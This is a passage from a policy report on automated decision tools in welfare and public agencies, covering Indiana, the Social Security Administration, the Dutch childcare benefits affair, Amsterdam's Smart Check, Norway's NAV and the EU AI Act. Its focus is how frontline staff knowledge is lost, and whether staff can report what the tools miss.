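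Eubanks reports that the state refused more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first counties did not switch until October 2007 and a recession began soon afterwards, which would have increased applications. The error rates are stronger evidence. Eubanks writes that the food stamp programme's combined error rate rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent, and that the state was wrongly refusing 12.2 percent of applicants.

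The best evidence comes from the gradual introduction of the system, which reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), compared counties that had switched with those that had not yet done so:

| Programme | Change in enrolment one year after the switch |
|---|---|
| Food stamps | −15% |
| Cash assistance | −24% |
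| Medicaid | −4% |

Wu and Meyer found that the people who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier than those who kept them, though some who dropped out may not have been entitled to benefits. A system meant to reduce fraud should have the opposite effect. Wu and Meyer measured the effect of the whole reorganisation, so they cannot separate the loss of a familiar caseworker from lost faxes and long waits on the phone.

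Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009. The state then set up a "hybrid" system, which brought back more face-to-face help in local offices but kept the call centres and central document processing. It did not fully restore the old arrangement, in which each family had its own caseworker. The state could rehire staff fairly quickly, but new caseworkers would still have had to get to know the families.

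Staff turnover can quickly erode this kind of knowledge. Suppose an office has 20 caseworkers who know their district well, and a fifth of those remaining leave each year. If their replacements rely on the tool and never get to know the district, about seven of the original 20 will be left after five years and two after ten. Staff will still be able to override the tool, but few will have the local knowledge to judge when they should. If the agency then tested whether its staff knew anything the tool did not, it might find that they added nothing and conclude that earlier staff had added nothing either.

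### Staff cuts at the Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, is making a similar change on a national scale. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also expanded its use of an AI agent to answer calls to its national phone line. That summer it moved about 1,000 employees from field offices to help answer those calls. For the 2026 financial year, it aimed to halve visits to field offices, from more than 31 million.

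Callers have benefited somewhat from this. In December 2025 the agency's inspector general reported that the average time to answer a call had fallen from about 30 minutes in January to about seven in September. This overstates the improvement, because the average counts people who ask for a call back as having waited no time. Even so, someone who only needs a payment date has no use for a caseworker's local knowledge and is better off with a quick answer.

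The risk is in cases that look routine but are not. Many disabled people have a relative who manages their benefits. A clerk who has seen the same man every year may notice that he now arrives with a stranger who answers all the questions. A correct name and date of birth would give an automated agent no sign of this change. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and phone waiting times cannot show it. The evidence from Social Security is therefore about fewer staff and less contact, and any loss of local knowledge is an inference from that.

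### Skills that fade without practice

Staff who keep their jobs can also lose skill because a tool does part of their work. The clearest measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

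This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change came so quickly. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been different after the tool arrived, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors also look for growths on a screen many times a day and get laboratory results soon afterwards. Caseworkers develop their skill more slowly and with less feedback, so it may not drop by the same amount.

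A case from office work is closer, though it has no such measurement. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), studied an accounting firm that had automated its clients' fixed-asset accounts. When the firm stopped using the software, employees found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. They had not noticed the loss while the software was running, because it kept producing acceptable results.

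Tools do not always weaken skill. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant failed. This may be because they still read each suggestion and decided what to send, which gave them thousands of examples of good replies, whereas the accountants had handed over the task itself. A counsellor gets some practice if she writes down her own estimate before seeing a score, but none if she only presses a button to accept it. Douglas County's rule of discussing the report before opening the tool may have been useful because it gave staff this practice, even if it made teams less willing to change their minds.

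### A model of knowledge collapse

Economists have begun to ask what happens if many people stop learning at once. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, presents a mathematical model of this. The paper has no data on actual workplaces, but it describes a cost that individual workers and managers would tend to overlook.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. A person who makes the effort to understand her own situation also adds a little to general knowledge. She gets the full benefit of understanding her situation but hardly any of the benefit of adding to what the community knows, so she has too little reason to make the effort. When an AI system starts giving people good advice about their own situations, they make less effort. Decisions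 improve at first, but general knowledge gets fewer additions and begins to shrink. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually disappears.

More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to follow its advice. This result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which is an assumption in the model that nobody has measured among caseworkers.

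The model also fits public agencies imperfectly. It assumes that AI is good at advising on particular situations, but the tools in job centres and child protection offices are often weakest at this. A counsellor who stops asking questions because she trusts the profile may lose local knowledge straight away, without any initial improvement in her decisions. The point about shared knowledge still applies, however. A counsellor who finds out why one homeless client cannot get work also learns something about local employers and hostels, which she can pass on to a colleague.

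Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn make everyone better off and a collapse of knowledge less likely. Poland had the beginnings of such a pool, because its software stored a written reason each time a counsellor changed a profile. But counsellors did not have to write a reason when they ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client.

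## Whether frontline staff could report what the tool missed

There is no public evidence that Poland's labour ministry used counsellors' written reasons to correct its questionnaire. To close a gap like the missing answer for homelessness, an agency needs a way for staff to report what they see to people who can change the tool or the policy.

### Four channels

An agency can consult staff while it designs a tool, let them override results in individual cases, and pool their overrides and comments to improve it. Staff can also take a problem to someone independent of their managers, such as an ombudsman or a union. In many countries they can make a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing that their employer cannot legally punish them for making.

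| Channel | When staff can use it | What it can change | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation during design | Before launch | The questions, the categories and the outcome to predict | Staff have not yet seen the tool's errors in real cases |
| Override | When a result looks wrong | One person's result | The next person with the same problem gets the same wrong result |
| Pooled review | Throughout the tool's use | The tool or the policy | Managers may collect comments and never answer them |
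| Independent route | When managers do not act | Whatever outsiders can persuade or force the agency to change | It is slow and can damage a career |

Consulting frontline staff is most useful before the agency decides what the tool should predict. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that helps decide which homeless people should get permanent housing first. It ranks them by how likely they are to make heavy use of costly public services in the next year. A young person who costs little now may suffer more, and cost more, over a lifetime than someone ranked higher. An outreach worker could point this out at a first meeting, but if the county waits to consult her until the interface is finished, she will mostly be able to comment on its layout.

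### How a pooled channel works

A pooled reporting channel starts with a brief record of what the tool missed. Workers should be able to file one whether they override the result, accept it reluctantly or cannot change it. Otherwise the agency will hear least from the offices where staff have the least discretion. Someone then groups the records by reason, so that 40 notes about the same missing question reach the designers as one problem.

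Next, the agency checks whether staff were right. Suppose a risk score selects benefit claims for investigation, and staff can add claims it did not select. In this invented example, random checks find errors in 8 percent of the claims the score did not select.

| Reason staff gave for adding a claim | Claims added | Claims with errors | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client mentioned a second job | 120 | 48 (40%) | Ask about second jobs on the form |
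| Rent is higher than the stated income | 80 | 24 (30%) | Add this comparison to the score |
| Client "seemed evasive" | 200 | 16 (8%) | Tell staff that this works no better than chance |

Staff who relied on evasiveness as a cue would probably never have discovered their mistake from their own cases. Later events cannot confirm whether a fixed entitlement, such as a level of home care, was set correctly. The agency can check these decisions by sending a second assessor to a sample of clients without telling her what the tool or the first assessor concluded.

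A named official with the power to change the tool has to answer each group of reports by a set date. The official can change the tool, refuse and explain why, or ask for more evidence. Staff need to see the answer, because workers who never hear back have little reason to report problems again.

### What staff could report in the earlier cases

In the table below, "no public evidence" means published accounts of the tool mention nothing of the kind, though it may still have happened inside the agency.

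| Deployment | Channels | What staff said or did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam fraud score | Staff made the final decision on entitlement | No public evidence | The city dropped the score after an outside review |
| CANS assessment of foster children | No public evidence | Told researchers that scores left out trauma and supportive people; inflated scores | No public evidence |
| Allegheny County risk score | Override, with a supervisor's approval at high scores | Followed faulty scores less often | The county replaced the model; no public evidence that overrides prompted this |
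| Douglas County risk score | Override | Objected that the score ignored the new allegation | The county updated the tool; no public evidence that objections prompted this |
| Australian home care | Trial feedback and email; no override of funding levels | Said that fixed answers misdescribed some clients | The form has free text, but it does not affect funding |
| Arkansas home care | No public evidence | No public evidence | Clients' lawsuits exposed errors |
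| Robodebt | Supervisors, a help desk and the press | Warned of false debts | The department added a manual check but kept averaging |
| Michigan fraud findings | No public evidence | No public evidence | Lawsuits brought compensation |
| Australian job-seeker penalties | Queries between departments | Asked what removing "must" from the law meant | Nothing, until outside lawyers noticed the error |
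| Los Angeles crime forecasts | Officers could ignore the map | Complained that they learned nothing new | No public evidence that complaints changed the forecasts |
| Dutch police forecasts | Intelligence officers could replace predictions | Substituted their own judgement | No public evidence that the algorithm changed |
| New York fire companies | Researchers' visits to crews; a court case | Opposed the closures | The closures went ahead |
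| Boston school timetable | Consultation on start times in general | No public evidence on school staff; parents protested | The city withdrew the timetable |
| Polish job centres | Override with a written reason | Changed 0.58 percent of profiles | No public evidence that the ministry used the reasons |

Several agencies let staff override or ignore the tool, but none is known to have changed its tool after reviewing those decisions together. The Australian home-care department came closest by counting assessors' suggestions by theme. The table probably makes agencies look worse than they are, because journalists and inquiries investigate tools that have caused trouble, and little is published when an office quietly corrects a form after a staff meeting.

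Clients sometimes pool what they know when an agency does not. Kersing describes a "Black Book of Welfare Abuses" that collected the bad experiences of Rotterdam's benefit recipients. Five of the recipients spoke to a council committee about the book in December 2021.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Benefits department of the Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

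The department used a risk score, estimated from past applications, to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that the tax office had also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff who checked a high-scoring claim were not told why it had scored high, so they could not tell whether there was an innocent explanation.

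Being selected for a check did so much harm partly because a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small mistake. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a year's childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance was €9,000, a mother who paid only €900 of her €1,000 share could lose the full €9,000.

| Approach | Allowance she keeps | Amount she must repay |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €9,000 |
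| Proportionate | €8,910 | €90 |

Under a proportionate calculation, a mother who has paid for 99 percent of her childcare keeps 99 percent of the allowance. The department used an all-or-nothing approach instead, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, supported it until October 2019. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, blames parliament as well as officials, because the law had no hardship clause. The department also refused payment plans to parents it decided had acted with malice or gross negligence. An official who knew that the mother had only miscounted could do very little for her.

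### The Palmen memo

The best-known internal warning came from Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser who joined the Benefits department in September 2016. She was not a frontline worker, and the teams that handled claims had hardly anyone with her expertise. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces what happened to her advice.

A manager had asked Palmen to look into the CAF-11 Hawaï case, in which the department stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency. On 8 March 2017 the department lost an appeal against one of these parents at the Council of State. Two days later Palmen wrote a memo concluding that the department had acted reprehensibly. It had used the wrong legal basis, had no working instructions for such an investigation, and had left objections unanswered for two years. She advised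 the department to uphold the parents' complaint, offer compensation and rethink its procedures.

One manager replied that this would be an exceptionally big issue, and wanted to change a sentence in which Palmen regretted not being consulted about the appeal, which she would have advised against. The management team discussed the memo briefly at an away-day on 14 March, then set up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer for some of the parents. Palmen had proposed a settlement. The group objected that parents would lose their right to appeal, and the department insisted that the parents hand over proof before it paid anything. The lawyer answered that demands for proof had caused many of the problems, and the talks failed. Palmen left in May, partly because she disagreed with where managers had placed her role in the organisation.

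The memo was then very hard to find. It had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody had filed it with the management team's papers. In 2018, auditors looking for documents on the case searched shared drives by file and folder name and missed it. By 2019, between 18 and 21 officials knew about it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a review by two members of parliament.

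In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the official who was collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone more senior. As far as PwC could establish, it had not got that far, because Palmen's managers had kept it within the department. The memo came out that October, after members of parliament found a reference to it in an old draft briefing.

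In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the state secretary agreed that more action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery. This is surely true for the parents in the Hawaï case. It is less certain that the memo would have ended the all-or-nothing approach, because the memo concerned one investigation and the courts still supported the rule.

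Independent oversight did not solve the problem quickly either. The National Ombudsman criticised the department's handling of the case in August 2017, but officials treated the case as isolated.

The department has since introduced "signal management", which is close to a pooled channel. It combines warnings from different sources and includes confirmed problems in a report on how the law is working. When the two members of parliament reviewed it in December 2022, they welcomed it but thought it was not yet fully worked out.

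### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare affair when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were sending some welfare applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted to use a risk score for this first screening instead, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

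Fraud investigators worked on the tool with data scientists, so some staff knowledge went into the design. No public evidence shows how far the city consulted the caseworkers whose screening the tool would replace. The city did consult its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

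In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and left out age. In March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected. He later asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city went ahead with the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as valuable, which is fair regarding the choice of inputs, but the council had no say over whether the pilot took place.

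Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and persuaded the city to run their tests on its confidential data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Its designers had chosen a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret.

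The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. In one test of the first version, this was 17.7 percent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent for Dutch nationals. Another common measure showed bias against Dutch nationals instead, since 39.6 percent of those flagged had done nothing that needed investigating, compared with 33.3 percent of flagged people without Dutch nationality. The city reweighted the cases in the training data until the gap on its chosen measure nearly disappeared.

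It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot measured whether the model treated groups equally and whether it found errors better than caseworkers did.

| Aim | Result of the live pilot |
|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | More investigations |
| A higher share of investigations that find a problem | Almost no change |
| Equal shares of wrongly flagged people | Women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged; Dutch nationals more likely than others |

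The model led to extra investigations because it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were justified, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. This is the selective labels problem again. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22 percent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, a gap that could plausibly arise by chance.

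*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, describes two ways for staff to correct the model. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a full investigation began, and income support staff could refer applications that the model had not flagged. Those referrals, with the reasons for them, would have been a good record of what the model's 15 inputs missed. There is no public evidence that the city collected or analysed them.

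Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He said later that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's decision to stop was reasonable because the model had no clear benefit to justify the risk. But screening went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

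### Translating casework for developers in Norway

Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration, NAV, did more to involve the staff who would use its system. In *Talking About Algorithms*, Geirbo and Røste (2023) studied how NAV automated parts of a benefit for parents caring for sick children. The rules-based algorithm gathers records, checks each legal condition and stops where a caseworker has to act.

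NAV released some experienced caseworkers from their daily work to join the project. The other caseworkers could all post questions and comments on a digital platform, and the project team discussed these posts at meetings with developers, designers and lawyers. The caseworkers on the team explained what their colleagues meant. For example, someone who had handled doctors' letters would see why a comment about one mattered when a developer might not.

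The team used the caseworkers' own vocabulary for the steps in the program, such as the "cut-off point" at which a person first becomes entitled to the benefit. Developers drew decision trees that showed which answers led to a rejection, so caseworkers could look for a wrong branch without reading code. Nobody expected caseworkers to learn programming tools. Writing out the rules also exposed gaps in the law. One rule depended on a 20 percent loss of income, and the team had to ask how it could apply to someone without a job.

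Some needs became clear only after the launch. Parents often made mistakes on their applications, and at first caseworkers could not correct them. NAV added a tool called Punch, which let staff enter the right information and override what the system had received. This routine part of the job had not come up in consultation during design, probably because people seldom think to mention things they do every day.

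This is one of the few documented cases in which staff experience with a tool led to a change in it. But Geirbo and Røste interviewed only five people and do not report how many comments staff posted or how many NAV acted on. Some knowledge was also lost. One caseworker said much of the work used to be in people's heads, as staff read a whole application before deciding. The new system split cases into small tasks, and some experienced staff felt they no longer owned the case.

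### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The December 2027 date applies to the welfare tools described here, which are stand-alone. It also applies to the law enforcement systems on the high-risk list, which are stand-alone too, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

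| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, usually the developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits and disregard or override its output |
| 26(2) | The agency using it | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| 26(5) | The agency using it | Monitor the system and report serious incidents and risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
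| 26(7) | The agency as employer | Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work |
| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |

Authority and support could help staff considerably in offices like the Polish job centres, where counsellors had five minutes per client. The monitoring duties also give agencies a use for staff observations, since an agency can hardly monitor a tool well without asking the people who use it. But the Act does not require agencies to group staff comments or answer them by a deadline. A question whose answers slightly understate many people's needs might never count as a serious incident.

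The duty to inform workers covers only those who are "subject to" a system, such as staff whose shifts or performance it assesses. A caseworker who uses a risk score on clients may not be covered. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, but a tool can miss something important without any breach of the Act.

These duties would also not apply to many of the tools that caused trouble. According to a recital to the Act, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The definition would probably exclude Poland's profiling formula, NAV's system and an equivalent of Robodebt, though it would probably include a tool like Smart Check.

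### The costs of listening to staff

A pooled channel takes staff time. Australia completed over 200,000 home-care assessments in 2024–25. If assessors had queried 2 percent of them, and each query had taken an assessor five minutes and a reviewer another 20, the total would have been about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job for a year. That is a small workload for a national programme. It would rise quickly if staff queried a quarter of the results, so an agency might then have to examine only a random sample from each group.

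Many staff comments will concern small irritations or repeat what a colleague said. Forty reports are weaker evidence if they all began with one person. Grouping the comments by office as well as by reason would help identify independent reports, since staff in distant offices are less likely to have copied each other.

Staff also have their own interests. New York's firefighters knew a lot about fires, but they also had jobs to protect when they opposed closures. At NAV, some of those who found the new system hardest had been the experts everyone used to consult. Their complaints could be accurate and still partly reflect their loss of status. The agency should check a claim no matter who makes it, and can give more weight to evidence that goes against the reporter's interest.

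If certain reasons reliably produce a better result, staff will learn to use them. If writing "rapidly worsening illness" raises a client's care level, assessors will soon write it for people whose illness is worsening slowly, much as American caseworkers raised CANS scores to keep foster placements together. An agency can ask for a doctor's letter to support that reason, but it cannot ask for a letter proving that a neighbour has stopped visiting. Where a reason can't be documented, the agency may have to accept some exaggeration and compare how often different assessors use it.

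The most serious danger is that managers act on a report before anyone has tested it. The Hawaï case itself began with local observations, in municipal health service reports that supposedly contained signs of fraud at the childminding agency. A team leader's review of the file in 2019 showed that the investigation of those signs had not met the standards in the tax authority's own audit handbook. The records were scattered and incomplete and did not justify what the department had done to the parents.
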